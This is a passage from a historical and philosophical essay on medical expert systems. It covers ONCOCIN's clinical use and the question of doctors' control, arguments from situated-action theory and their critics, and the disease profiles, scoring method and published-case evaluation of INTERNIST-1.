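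The Reasoner could apply rules both forwards and backwards. A new entry triggered the rules that used it, and when a rule needed a value that was missing, the program worked backwards through the rules to find it, as MYCIN had done. For some facts, it could use a default value if every other method failed. The program could therefore sometimes produce a plan despite a blank field, but that plan might rest on an assumption the doctor had not made.

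### Interruptions and small changes of dose

Doctors who used the first version objected to two of its features. One was that the Interviewer interrupted data entry to request facts that the Reasoner needed but the flow sheet did not include. Doctors found this annoying, so the builders moved such questions to a later part of the flow sheet and let doctors leave them unanswered.

Doctors also disliked having to justify small changes to a dose. In the invented example, ONCOCIN recommended 90 milligrams. If the drug came in 50-milligram tablets, a sensible doctor might prescribe two, for a total of 100 milligrams. The first version required a justification even for changes this small. The builders then asked the oncologists on their team to set a range for each drug within which a change would count as insignificant, and the program stopped requiring reasons for those changes. The builders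 also changed the program to recommend the doctor's dose from the previous visit if it was still acceptable.

Both complaints were about control. The interruptions limited the doctor's choice of what to enter and when. The requests for justification left the doctor free to change a dose but made each change more work. The builders had no obvious reason to exaggerate these complaints, since they reported them as faults in their own design, years before Lipscombe published a theory about control. They do not say how many doctors complained or whether anyone stopped using ONCOCIN as a result.

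Some users asked for a printed progress note, and the builders report that the system became more attractive to use as soon as they added one, because doctors no longer had to dictate their notes. At first, ONCOCIN ran only on the three mornings a week when most of the lymphoma patients came in, so the computer records of some patients who came at other times fell out of date. The builders therefore made the program available whenever one of its patients had an appointment. It warned doctors when the computer was likely to be slow, but they often continued anyway.

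The clinic also had a data manager who trained the doctors, kept the records current and helped whenever the system was running. The builders considered this role particularly crucial and thought that the wrong person in it could make the system seem difficult and unwelcome. The data manager's help is another reason not to attribute ONCOCIN's acceptance solely to control over decisions.

### The advice and the records

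The group formally studied doctors' attitudes, the quality of treatment decisions, and the completeness and accuracy of the data. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a comparison of ONCOCIN with human experts in December 1985. Larry Fagan, the project director, discussed it in *The melding of artificial intelligence and medicine*, an undated Stanford newspaper article, and said the program had performed excellently relative to the physicians who treated cancer patients at Stanford. His remark is only modest evidence of the advice's quality, because he was describing his own project and gave no figures in the article. Such a comparison also cannot show how much the program influenced the doctors who used it.

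Studying the trial data required complete records, but ONCOCIN let doctors skip most of the form. Forcing them to fill in every field would have produced fuller records but taken away the freedom that the builders thought doctors wanted. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* describes this question as still under investigation and gives no results. The progress note gave doctors a gentler incentive to enter data, since its quality depended on what they had entered.

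### What became of ONCOCIN

In 1984, ONCOCIN's builders wrote that the program was still an exception to the clinic's daily routine because it covered only a limited number of patients and protocols. They had encoded the protocols for Hodgkin's disease, non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, breast cancer and oat cell carcinoma, but had not yet released those for oat cell carcinoma for routine use. They expected to integrate the program fully into the clinic within a few years. They also planned to move it from a large computer shared with other researchers to a workstation, a powerful desktop machine that other hospitals and doctors' offices could install.

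The move to workstations interrupted the clinic's use of ONCOCIN. *The melding of artificial intelligence and medicine*, which appeared no earlier than December 1985, reports that the large-computer prototype had recently been removed from the clinic in anticipation of the new version. The workstation version would have a mouse and windows, but the screen would still look like the paper chart. The ONCOCIN team had proposed testing it outside Stanford with the Northern California Oncology Group.

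From 1986, work on ONCOCIN continued within SUMEX-AIM, a national computing resource for medical artificial intelligence based at Stanford. Wider distribution was one of the aims. The program seems to have returned to the clinic. In a 1988 progress report, Shortliffe mentioned a clinic machine that ran ONCOCIN and a plan to let support staff view its screen remotely when a physician called with a problem. A year later, SUMEX-AIM still listed ONCOCIN's patient charts among the uses of its laser printers. It is unclear when the clinic stopped using the program.

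ONCOCIN got much further into clinical use than MYCIN, but the evidence of its use comes from a single clinic, where its builders were on hand to fix it. Its acceptance there is weak evidence of what would have happened in a hospital that bought the program without its builders' help.

### Who controlled the treatment?

Lipscombe used ONCOCIN as an example of a problem-solving program, one that works out the answer for the doctor, and contrasted it with a diagnostic program called QMR. On this view, practical control stayed with ONCOCIN. Its builders, however, stressed at their training sessions that the physician was the "ultimate decision maker" and that the computer was there to provide reminders about the protocol and collect data.

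The two descriptions are compatible because the builders' was about formal authority and Lipscombe's was about practical control. We can use the six questions at the start of this report to help see where each description applies.

| Question | ONCOCIN after the changes |
|---|---|
| Who starts the consultation? | The doctor, as part of completing the flow sheet |
| Who chooses the facts that enter? | Mostly the doctor, within the categories on the form; the program requires two blood counts and any recent radiation therapy |
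| Who steers the reasoning? | The program, using rules based largely on the protocol |
| Who puts forward the first plan? | The program |
| Who can change it, and at what effort? | The doctor, who may have to justify a change of dose outside the set range |
| Who answers for the result? | The doctor |

Lipscombe's description fits the reasoning and the first plan. The doctor had already examined the patient and might have had a treatment in mind, but the program presented a complete plan before the doctor had to commit to one. The plan was not always easy to predict. Fagan explained in the newspaper article that the group gave the computer knowledge and instructions for combining that knowledge, rather than telling it what to recommend in every situation. In a very large program, he said, "the result is often unexpected."

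Lipscombe's complaint seems weak to me in routine cases, because the protocol already imposed much of this control before ONCOCIN existed. A doctor who treats patients in a trial has accepted that a document will largely determine the drugs and doses, and the trial cannot give a clear result if every doctor does something different. A doctor may depart from the protocol simply by forgetting that a patient should receive 75% of the earlier dose after an aborted cycle, and a program that prevents this mistake takes away very little judgement.

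It is stronger where the protocol does not settle the treatment. Shortliffe and colleagues give two examples from the lymphoma protocols. If there is evidence that the disease has extended, the doctor should refer the patient to the lymphoma clinic. If the drug vincristine is causing significant toxicity, the doctor should "consider substituting velban", another drug. The protocol gives no guidance on how to weigh this choice. The builders saw such gaps as a problem because doctors handled them differently, which made the trial results harder to trust. They wanted to write rules for these cases, and by 1984 the knowledge base included some judgements from Stanford's oncologists about how to respond to unusual situations.

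These added rules shift part of the decision from the doctor who has examined the patient to a specialist who wrote the rules beforehand. The specialist may well know more about the drug, and consistent decisions help the trial. But vincristine can numb the fingers, and numbness that one patient hardly notices could end a violinist's career. If the rule doesn't account for the patient's occupation, the doctor has to notice the omission and change the plan.

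ONCOCIN stored the changes doctors made to its recommendations, but neither of the builders' two accounts reports how many there were. Frequent changes would suggest that doctors were exercising their own judgement. Few changes would be harder to interpret, because doctors may have agreed with good advice or simply accepted whatever appeared on the screen. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to know what each doctor intended to prescribe before seeing the program's plan. The group was already experimenting with a version of ONCOCIN that commented on the doctor's own plan and offered advice only on request.

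## The argument that people construct knowledge in the situation where they use it

ONCOCIN's builders returned some control to doctors because doctors had complained. In a 1989 article, Lipscombe gave a reason in principle for returning much more. Lipscombe also wrote a University of Bath thesis on computer diagnosis, *Minds, machines and medicine* (1990).

The argument below follows the article's abstract, except for the third step, which comes from the works Lipscombe cites.

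1. Settling a medical case takes many abilities, and an expert system can replace only a narrow range of them.
2. Using knowledge is constructive. People do not retrieve a ready-made meaning for a fact or a rule, but work out what it means in the case in front of them.
3. A rule base cannot do this, because its authors fixed its terms and conditions before the case arose.
4. Most medical expert systems nevertheless take practical control of the decision and leave the doctor a limited role.

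The conclusion is that these systems fail when someone has to work out afresh what the stored knowledge means. Practical control should therefore return to the doctor, and the program should help examine the problem instead of solving it.

In an invented case, a woman comes to hospital with a serious infection that penicillin would treat well. Her chart says "penicillin allergy", and the hospital's program has a rule that excludes penicillin for anyone with that allergy, so it recommends a different drug. Her doctor asks what happened when she took penicillin. She says she had an upset stomach while taking the tablets as a child, and that her mother told every doctor afterwards that she was allergic. An upset stomach is a common side effect of antibiotics and is little evidence of an allergy. If she had said that her throat swelled up within minutes of the first tablet, the same chart entry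 would have been an excellent reason to avoid the drug.

The rule is sensible, and a nurse who hears the word "allergic" is right to write it down. But the entry can mean very different things, and the doctor finds out which by asking. She thinks to ask because she knows how such entries get into charts. In Lipscombe's view, asking is part of using medical knowledge, and a program that has already excluded penicillin has skipped that step.

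Even if the argument is right that rule bases fail in such cases, returning control to the doctor helps only if the doctor is reasonably good at working out what to do.

### Suchman's photocopier

Much of the support for Lipscombe's argument comes from outside medicine. In the early 1980s Xerox had a large photocopier that many people found hard to use. *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) explains that the company responded with an "expert help system", designed to understand users who could not understand the machine. Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied what happened when people first tried the system in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985). Lipscombe cites the book that she published from this work in 1987.

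The help system began with questions about the user's originals and the copies wanted. It used the answers to select a plan for the job and displayed the plan as instructions, a few at a time. The last instruction on each display called for an action that the copier could detect, such as putting paper in a tray. When the copier detected that action, it showed the next display. The designers assumed that a user who had done the right thing had understood the instructions.

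Suchman set out her transcripts in four columns. Two recorded what the users said and did that the copier could not detect, and what they did that it could detect. The other two recorded what the copier displayed and the designers' reason for displaying it. This layout shows exactly where the users' understanding of what was happening differed from the one designed into the copier.

In one session, two people wanted four copies of a document with several pages. The display instructed them to put all their originals in the document handler. They put in only the first page, probably because older copiers took pages one at a time. The program required only that the sensor detect paper, so the next display instructed them to press Start. The copier made four copies of page one and displayed a message that the copies had been made. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked, looking at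 the display, which showed nothing to suggest otherwise. She replaced the first page with the second. The program was still finishing the first job and displayed an instruction to remove the original, so the users and the copier were each waiting for the other to act.

Anyone who knew the copier would have understood the problem as soon as she asked her question, but the program had access only to the paper in the tray.

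In another session, two people made the opposite mistake. They wanted five copies of a bound document, and the copier needed an unbound master first. When they made the first page of the master, they saw only one copy and concluded that something had gone wrong. They asked each other what to do, but the program had detected no fault and offered no remedy.

Suchman contrasted a European navigator, who plots a course and tries to stay on it, with a navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk, who starts with a destination and steers by the wind, waves and stars as he goes. She argued that all action, however carefully planned, is basically like the Trukese navigator's. Plans are vague because nobody can foresee the details, so people fill them in from the circumstances. This is what she and others meant by calling action "situated". In her view, the designers had mistaken the plan for the action.

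The penicillin entry is like the single sheet in the document handler. It satisfies the program's condition, but the program cannot detect whether it does so in the way the rule's writers intended.

The study is good evidence that designers fail to foresee what new users will do, but weaker evidence about what machines in general can do, since this one had only a few sensors and no way to receive spoken questions. Suchman acknowledged that engineers could easily add a test for this mistake, such as requiring more than one page. She replied that observers had learned what the users intended from their talk, and that a test was a substitute for hearing it. That is true, but a good enough substitute might satisfy most users of a photocopier.

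### Breakdowns and rules about rules

Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores made a related argument in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which Lipscombe also cites. They used the word "breakdown" for the moment when a tool stops working smoothly and its user suddenly notices it. A practised driver going round a bend, for example, does not think about the steering wheel until something goes wrong. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, quote Winograd and Flores's example of someone who tries to send an electronic message to a friend, gets the reply "Mailbox server is reloading," and now has to think about servers.

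Winograd and Flores thought that programmers cannot avoid causing breakdowns when they imitate human judgement. The programmer has to describe the situation beforehand as a set of alternatives with properties, and that description comes from the programmer's understanding, not the user's. They recommended that designers anticipate the breakdowns and build tools that make the most of people's perception and understanding. Lipscombe took a very similar view, preferring programs that help the doctor to examine a problem.

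The penicillin case is also worrying because it may go unnoticed, unlike a breakdown. If the program removes penicillin from the list before the doctor sees it, the recommendation looks normal and nothing prompts her to ask about the allergy.

In *Book reviews*, by Wyatt, O'Malley and colleagues, Claire O'Malley complained that Winograd and Flores's book caricatured research on natural language "to the extent of creating a straw man". She found their ideas stimulating but thought that neither their theory of design nor their example system delivered what they had promised.

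The point about rules comes from Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, who followed Wittgenstein in arguing that a rule does not determine how it should be applied. People have to decide whether a case falls under the rule, and a second rule for deciding that would also need interpreting. They learn to do this largely by working alongside others who already can. *The Modified Imitation Game* describes this as the sociological account of expertise, which emphasises tacit knowledge (knowledge that is hard to state) and how people acquire it through socialisation.

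Suchman uses an example from a study of science lessons to show what written instructions leave out. A class of eight- and nine-year-olds took turns at an experiment with two identical pans of water. After one child failed with the first pan and another succeeded with the second, the children decided that the second pan was lucky, and soon nobody would use the other. An adult knows that the choice of pan makes no difference, but instructions cannot list everything that makes no difference, because the list would be endless.

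A programmer might improve the allergy rule by adding an exception to ignore the entry if the patient had only an upset stomach. Then a patient reports vomiting and a faint rash that may have been there already. The exception doesn't specify whether this counts as "only an upset stomach". The programmer can add another exception for this case, and more for later cases.

Collins's point shows that the exceptions will never cover every possible case, but the remaining failures could still be rare. After five exceptions the rule might go wrong for one patient in ten thousand, which would be better than most doctors manage. Whether this is true of a field of medicine has to be tested, and ripple-down rules, a method of patching a rule base case by case, later provided a practical test.

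### A builder changes his mind

William Clancey criticised the hidden structure of MYCIN's rules in 1983 and later went much further. In *Guidon-Manage Revisited* (Clancey, 1993), he looked back on the teaching programs he had developed at Stanford from 1975 to 1987. After more than a decade, he felt he could no longer claim to be developing programs for medicine, because "not a single program I worked on was in routine use (not even Mycin)".

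He now argued that "Practice cannot be reduced to theory." Models of what people know are useful, he wrote, but no model can describe that knowledge completely, because people interpret the model each time they use it. He gave the example of a conference that limited the length of papers. A reviewer asked how strictly to apply the limit, and a more experienced colleague replied, in effect, that reviewers should be reasonable. Nobody had decided whether to measure indented quotations separately, and there was no end to such questions. Each time reviewers judged a case, they also helped to settle what the rule meant in their community.

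Clancey describes his earlier assumptions more specifically than his theory. His group had believed that a physician carries a single diagnostic procedure in memory and applies it everywhere, whether in an emergency ward or a computer scientist's office. They saw the hospital only as a place to find physicians applying it. Although they were building a program for medical students, they gave almost no thought to when or where students would use it. At one point they visited the medical library to see whether a machine would fit there.

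Clancey was well placed to judge, since he had spent years trying to do what he now thought impossible. But his programs could have gone unused for the second reason alone, because a group that never asks how students spend their day may build something useless even if the theory of knowledge behind it is correct. He proposed involving teachers and students in the design from the start and revising the program while they use it, which would be sensible on either theory. He also suggested that an expert system could give people something to discuss with each other instead of replacing one of them, an idea that resembles Lipscombe's problem-analysis.

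Berg's book on attempts to rationalise medical work draws on fieldwork and covers protocols, decision analysis and expert systems. Advocates said that such tools would turn the art of medicine into a science, and critics said that formal tools could not replace people in real work. Berg took neither side and studied how the tools and medical practice change each other once a hospital starts using the tools.

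This complicates Lipscombe's third step, which treats the rule base as fixed and the situation as external to it. Staff who know that the word "allergy" will make a program exclude a drug may start to write down the reaction as well. The programmers may then add a box for it. After a year, the program handles the woman with the upset stomach correctly, although her doctor has one more box to fill in. People still construct the knowledge, but they do some of that work when they change the form rather than at the bedside.

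### The symbolic reply

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University made the most determined reply to the situated view. Simon had helped found the approach that Suchman and Winograd were attacking, which treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols. Vera and Simon define a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that can stand for something, such as an object, a sensation or a movement. A symbol system stores these patterns, creates new ones from what it senses, and uses them to produce actions.

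This definition does not require a fixed plan. Their example of a simple rule is "If the road curves to the left—turn to the left." As they understand him, Wittgenstein objects that such a rule works only with a full description of the situations it applies to. They answer that the rule needs no such description. If the road forks, other rules direct the driver's attention to the branch that counts as "the road", and the rule about turning does not change. They add that Old Mother Hubbard could see that her cupboard was bare without listing all the foods that were not in it.

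Vera and Simon also reject what Suchman wrote about canoeing. She said that a canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but when it comes to the details "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on skill. They think that anyone likely to abandon the plan would be foolish to attempt the rapids, and that Suchman misunderstood what a plan is. In their view, a good plan is a strategy for choosing each action in the light of current information, and includes ways to recover after drifting off course.

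Vera and Simon also answered those who, like Winograd and Flores, stressed that skilled users stop noticing their tools. A driver is unaware of the muscle movements that turn the wheel, but the driver's brain may still be processing symbols.

Their reply, applied to the penicillin case, is that someone can add a rule that tells the program to ask what happened if the chart lists an allergy but no reaction. The answer then determines which other rules apply. MYCIN could already ask a doctor about matters that its rules treated as relevant, so a rule-based program could also ask the doctor's question.

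This refutes the strong claim that no system of symbols could respond to circumstances. It is weaker against Lipscombe's practical claim, because somebody still has to think of the rule before the patient arrives. Vera and Simon complain that Winograd and Flores ignored symbolic programs that continually revise their own description of a problem and the alternatives available. The objection may well not apply to such programs, but MYCIN and ONCOCIN were not among them, since their vocabulary changed only when their builders changed it.

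Clancey answered Vera and Simon in the same journal. In *Situated action* (1993), he argued that the symbols in a program are stored descriptions that people create and interpret, whereas representations in the brain are neither fixed forms nor written in a language. *Situated cognition*, an outside assessment, concludes that Vera and Simon rebutted many of the situated claims but overlooked an important reading of them. Vimla Patel and colleagues, who study how doctors reason, defended internal representations as part of any account of clinical thinking.

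Lipscombe's argument does not depend on which side of this dispute is right. Doctors may think with symbolic rules, and those rules may be far more numerous and flexible than the several hundred in a program. Even if they do, the woman's doctor would still ask a question that the program did not. The argument is therefore easier to defend if it rests on the fixed vocabulary of the rule bases that people actually built rather than on a theory of the human brain.

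### Are doctors any good at it?

Other critics would accept all of this and still deny doctors control. They think doctors may interpret each case afresh but often do it badly.

Criticism of doctors' intuitive judgement is older than expert systems. In a founding paper on computer diagnosis, discussed on the podcast Bedside Rounds, Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted argued that doctors' diagnoses were largely intuitive and prone to error. They wanted to base diagnosis on probability, but they did not expect doctors to think this way because they considered computers far better suited to the calculations.

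In the 1950s, Paul Meehl began comparing clinicians' predictions with those of fixed formulas, and decades later William Grove and colleagues pooled a large number of such studies. The formulas usually equalled or beat the clinicians. One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same fact the same weight, while a clinician may give too much weight to whatever seems striking about the patient in the room. Seeing each case as special can be useful, but it can also lead to errors if most cases are ordinary.

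Meehl himself described an exception. Suppose a formula predicts reliably that a certain man will go to the cinema this evening. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The woman's upset stomach is a similar exception, because it changes the meaning of everything else and the formula has no place for it. But doctors who are allowed to override a formula for such exceptions may start to see them in too many cases. If they override it too often, they lose the advantage it gave them.

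These studies are strong evidence against a general preference for the doctor's judgement. They do not fully answer Lipscombe, because a formula works on facts that somebody has already selected and recorded, such as "Penicillin allergy: yes". The studies show that people are often poor at combining facts, but people may still be needed to establish what the facts are.

Lawrence Weed, an American physician, thought that doctors were unreliable at that stage too. He and his son blamed failures of diagnosis on misplaced dependence on the judgement of expert physicians, whose minds cannot retrieve and process enough information. Their example was acute abdominal pain, for which the medical literature gives more than 80 possible causes. Telling these apart at the start involves close to 400 simple findings from the patient's history, examination and basic tests. A doctor remembers only some of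 the causes and checks only some of the findings, and which findings are checked varies from doctor to doctor.

The Weeds wanted to divide the work into two stages. In the first, software specifies which findings to collect for the problem, matches the patient's answers against each possible cause, and displays the evidence for and against each one. The doctor may not leave out a finding because it seems unnecessary. If there is no time to check it, the record must show it as unknown, so that nobody mistakes it for a negative result. The doctor and the patient add their own judgements and any further facts they think matter only after this. In the second stage, they choose among the options.

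Weed did not want anyone to call these tools expert systems or artificial intelligence. Those names suggested that the aim was to copy an expert, and he thought experts were the wrong standard.

His proposal takes control of fact-gathering away from the doctor more firmly than MYCIN did, and the penicillin case shows why that might help. A doctor can ask what happened, but at two in the morning, with six other patients waiting, may see "penicillin allergy" and simply pick another drug. The ability Lipscombe credits people with doesn't help when they don't use it. A tool that requires an answer to "What was the reaction?" would make the doctor ask every time.

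There is little evidence for Weed's tools compared with the evidence for formulas. He and his son relied on the experience of a few practitioners, and they disclosed small shareholdings in a company that sold software based on one of the tools. The people who write the list of questions can also fail to foresee what matters, just as people who write a rule base can. Weed partly allowed for this by letting the doctor and patient add to the record afterwards.

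His division of the work does expose a weakness in Lipscombe's conclusion. Lipscombe concludes that the doctor should have practical control because the program cannot do all of this, but control can be divided. A program could require a minimum set of questions while the doctor decides what the answers mean and what else to ask. The program would then make it harder to forget the question about the reaction, and the doctor could still notice that the story came from the patient's mother.

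### From rule bases to other machines

The argument holds in a limited form for rule bases. If its authors did not foresee a circumstance, the program cannot take account of it until a person intervenes. Philosophy cannot establish how often this harms patients, but such harm is probably rare in a narrow field with standard measurements and more common in general medicine.

The argument would cover all machines only if it showed that no machine can work out what a fact means in a new situation. Lipscombe's third step cannot show this, because it depends on authors fixing the terms and conditions in advance. Nobody writes medical rules for a language model. A doctor can type that the patient was sick after taking some tablets when she was six and that her mother called it an allergy, and the program can respond even if no programmer anticipated the story. A defender of Lipscombe would need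 a different reason to expect failure, for example that the program handles only stories similar to those in its training text.

Suchman's argument applies to language models better than Collins's does. The copier could detect the paper in its tray but not the conversation beside it. A language model that reads a hospital record is also limited to what someone wrote there. If the record contains only "penicillin allergy", the model can't tell that the reaction was an upset stomach, however good it is with language, and neither can a doctor who reads only the chart. The model has to ask, or someone has to tell it. Because the limit is one of access, engineers can reduce it by giving the model more of the record or letting it talk to the patient.

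Recent research on context in medicine mostly concerns what clinicians need. The scoping review *Context factors in clinical decision-making* describes clinical decisions as dependent on context and often made without all the relevant information. It lists medical history and patient preferences among the complicating factors. Lipscombe starts from a similar view, but the review treats it as a reason to use decision support, because a program can combine information from many sources.

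Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, went back to interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts tended to stress technical characteristics and performance measures. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on a result in their own work, and the information they needed varied with their role and setting. They also learned about the systems by experimenting with them, which the researchers call tinkering. These findings fit Clancey's and Berg's accounts of how people make a tool meaningful by using it.

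However, the interviews examined people's understanding of machines and did not address how machines understand patients. They also provide little evidence about language models, because only one of the clinicians had experience of generative AI. Five had worked with prediction models and two with imaging systems. The group was small, and 18 of the 26 clinicians invited had declined.

A direct test would need pairs of patients with identical charts but different histories. Both charts might say "penicillin allergy" when the drug gave one patient an upset stomach and the other a swollen throat. The researchers would reveal the history only in answer to a question, then record whether the program prompted for it and whether its advice changed correctly. They would also need to include circumstances too unusual to appear in any textbook, and give the same cases to doctors working under ordinary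 time pressure. If the program did as well as the doctors on the unusual cases, Lipscombe's argument would apply to rule bases but not to machines in general.

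## INTERNIST-1 and QMR: from computer consultant to reference tool

Lipscombe's example of a program that returned control to the doctor was Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which a group at the University of Pittsburgh developed in the 1980s. It replaced the group's earlier program, INTERNIST-1, which took in a whole case and worked out the diagnoses itself. Both programs used the same medical knowledge, but QMR left much more of the reasoning to the doctor. Comparing them therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of control than comparing MYCIN with ONCOCIN does, although QMR was also faster and ran on an ordinary personal computer.

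The project began with Jack Myers, who chaired Pittsburgh's department of medicine until 1970. As he recalls in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, he had noticed that internal medicine had grown too large for any one person to know, and that busy doctors with all the relevant facts often failed to think of the right disease, especially if it was unusual. He explained his reasoning on dozens of published cases, step by step, to Harry Pople, a computer scientist who knew no medicine, and Pople wrote programs to imitate it. Their first program reasoned from anatomy and the causes of disease. It was very slow and often got stuck in loops, so they replaced it in 1972 with a much simpler one.

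### Disease profiles and their three numbers

INTERNIST-1 stored disease profiles instead of if-then rules. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) report in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* that it had over 500 profiles and about 3,550 possible findings, which had taken 15 person-years of work. The program could also use the profiles in reverse to list all the diseases that might explain a given finding.

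Each finding in a disease profile has two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and the frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, fever has an evoking strength of 0 and a frequency of 4. Most patients with the disease have a fever, but so many other illnesses cause fever that it barely suggests this one.

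The weight for clinical importance, called import, runs from 1 to 5 and is the same whatever the disease. In Myers's examples, loss of appetite has an import of 1 and a massively enlarged spleen has an import of 5.

*A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes how the group arrived at the numbers. A contributor, often a medical student, spent two to four weeks on one disease and read 50 to 250 articles. A finding entered the profile only if two separate groups had observed it in patients. The frequencies came from these articles, while the evoking strengths came mainly from the judgement of Myers and other senior clinicians.

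Miller also points out that storing findings and leaving out treatments has an advantage, because the best drugs for a disease may change within a few years but the signs of the untreated disease change very slowly. He estimates that 1% to 3% of a typical profile needs changing each year. The project thus largely avoided the problem that had made MYCIN's antibiotic rules out of date within five years.

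### Scoring two diseases

INTERNIST-1 converted the three numbers into points. A disease gained points for each of the patient's findings that it could explain. It lost points for each finding it could not explain, and for each finding it normally causes that the patient did not have.

| Number | Evoking strength: finding present and in the profile | Frequency: finding in the profile but absent | Import: finding present but not in the profile |
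|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

A disease also received a bonus if the program had already settled on a related one.

Suppose a patient has jaundice, tenderness under the right ribs, no appetite and a long history of alcoholism, but no fever. The next table compares the scores for alcoholic hepatitis, based on its published profile, and a rival diagnosis, a blocked bile duct. The numbers for the blocked bile duct, and the import of 3 for alcoholism, are invented for illustration.

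| Finding | Alcoholic hepatitis (published values) | Blocked bile duct (invented values) |
|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1: +4 | Evoking strength 2: +10 |
| Tenderness under the right ribs | Evoking strength 2: +10 | Evoking strength 2: +10 |
| Loss of appetite | Evoking strength 0: +1 | Evoking strength 0: +1 |
| History of alcoholism | Evoking strength 2: +10 | Not in the profile, import 3: −10 |
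| No fever | Frequency 4: −15 | Frequency 3: −7 |
| Total | 10 | 4 |

Alcoholic hepatitis leads by six points. Before comparing the two diseases, the program had to determine whether they were rivals or whether the patient might have both. It treated two diseases as rivals if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Here alcoholic hepatitis explains all the findings, so the two are rivals. If an X-ray had also shown a gallstone, each disease would have explained something the other did not, and the program would have considered that the patient might have both.

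The program settled on the leading disease if it was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest rival, slightly more than the 80 points a disease received for a finding that occurs in no other disease. With a lead of 46 to 89 points, it asked questions that might confirm the leader. If two to four diseases were within 45 points of each other, as in this example, it looked for questions that would distinguish between them. If five or more were that close, it tried to rule some out.

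Recording that a patient has no fever affects the scores differently from leaving fever out. If the doctor had left it out, neither disease would have lost points for it, and the scores would have been 25 and 11, a lead of fourteen points instead of six. The Pittsburgh group later compared how different people entered the same printed case histories into QMR, and found that the entries varied more for negative findings than for positive ones.

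The scoring also counted some evidence twice, as MYCIN's certainty factors did. People with raised conjugated bilirubin, a yellow pigment, in their blood usually have bilirubin in their urine too. Each finding has an evoking strength of 2 for alcoholic hepatitis, which is worth 10 points, so the disease receives 20 points for a single abnormality. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that this gave an unfair advantage to the most common explanation for a set of findings.

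### A case in the program's hands

Unlike MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 let the doctor start the consultation by entering findings. Miller and colleagues print a consultation about a woman over 55 with jaundice and a swollen abdomen. The user first enters 50 findings that are present and 15 that are absent, each in the program's wording. The user then types "GO", and the program takes control.

INTERNIST-1 first displays the findings it is disregarding, among them the patient's sharp chest pain and sudden breathlessness, and those it is considering. It has narrowed the problem to two liver diseases, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis, and tries to tell them apart. A low cholesterol would favour hepatitis, but nobody has recorded her cholesterol. After a few more questions, about fatty deposits in the skin and about her blood cells and kidneys, it concludes that she has chronic active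 hepatitis. It then removes the findings that this diagnosis explains and starts again on the rest, diagnosing two complications of liver disease one after the other.

The doctor chose which facts to enter first, and the program decided which of them belonged together, which to set aside temporarily and when to stop asking questions. It could not reverse a diagnosis, even if later answers contradicted it.

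Miller later estimated that a case usually took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the patient's history into the program's vocabulary, type it in and then watch the program work slowly through the case. The doctor also needed an account on the SUMEX-AIM computer at Stanford, which depended on federal grants. These obstacles would have kept most doctors away even if they had been happy to let the program do the reasoning.

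### The test on published cases

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on clinicopathological conferences, difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as exercises. An invited expert, the discussant, reasons through the case, and a pathologist then reveals the answer. The group used cases from 1969, a year it had not drawn on in developing the program, and entered only the findings the discussant had been given. They compared the program's diagnoses with those of the discussants and of the doctors who had treated the patients at Massachusetts General Hospital.

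The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. A tentative diagnosis counted as correct only if the right disease was at the top of the list.

| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital doctors | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong disease, definite | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong disease, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), the hospital doctors 28 (65%) and the discussants 35 (81%). The program named slightly fewer diseases that the patients did not have. For 11 of the 18 diagnoses it missed, the hospital doctors or the discussant missed the diagnosis too.

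That is a remarkable result for a program that adds up points, but the choice of cases favoured it. The group had looked at 42 consecutive cases and kept only the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base. In the other 23, the program was certain to miss at least one major diagnosis, because it could not name a disease it had no profile for. The test is reasonable evidence of how well the method worked when the program had the necessary knowledge, but it overstates how much the program would have helped a doctor with the next difficult patient. Miller and colleagues themselves wrote that it was not yet reliable enough for clinical use.

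Many of its mistakes came from circumstances that the profiles could not express, such as timing. The program put all of a patient's findings into a single list, regardless of the order in which they had appeared. Miller later illustrated the problem with appendicitis, in which pain typically begins around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen some hours later and is followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a long-term inflammation of the bowel, may have had the lower right pain and the fever for a long time before the pain around the navel begins. The program would have received the same findings for both patients, except that one doctor would enter the abdominal pain as "acute" and the other as "chronic".

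The program also handled anatomy poorly. In one test case, it could not tell whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the patient's stomach, and it diagnosed liver cancer when the patient had pancreatitis. It was poor at judging severity too. One failure came from not recognising how low a patient's potassium was, and another from not recognising how far an inflammation of the blood vessels had spread.

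The most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. For example, low potassium can help cause hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance in patients with liver disease. The program's profile of encephalopathy listed low potassium but not which came first, so once the program had diagnosed encephalopathy, it treated the low potassium as explained and did not look for its cause.

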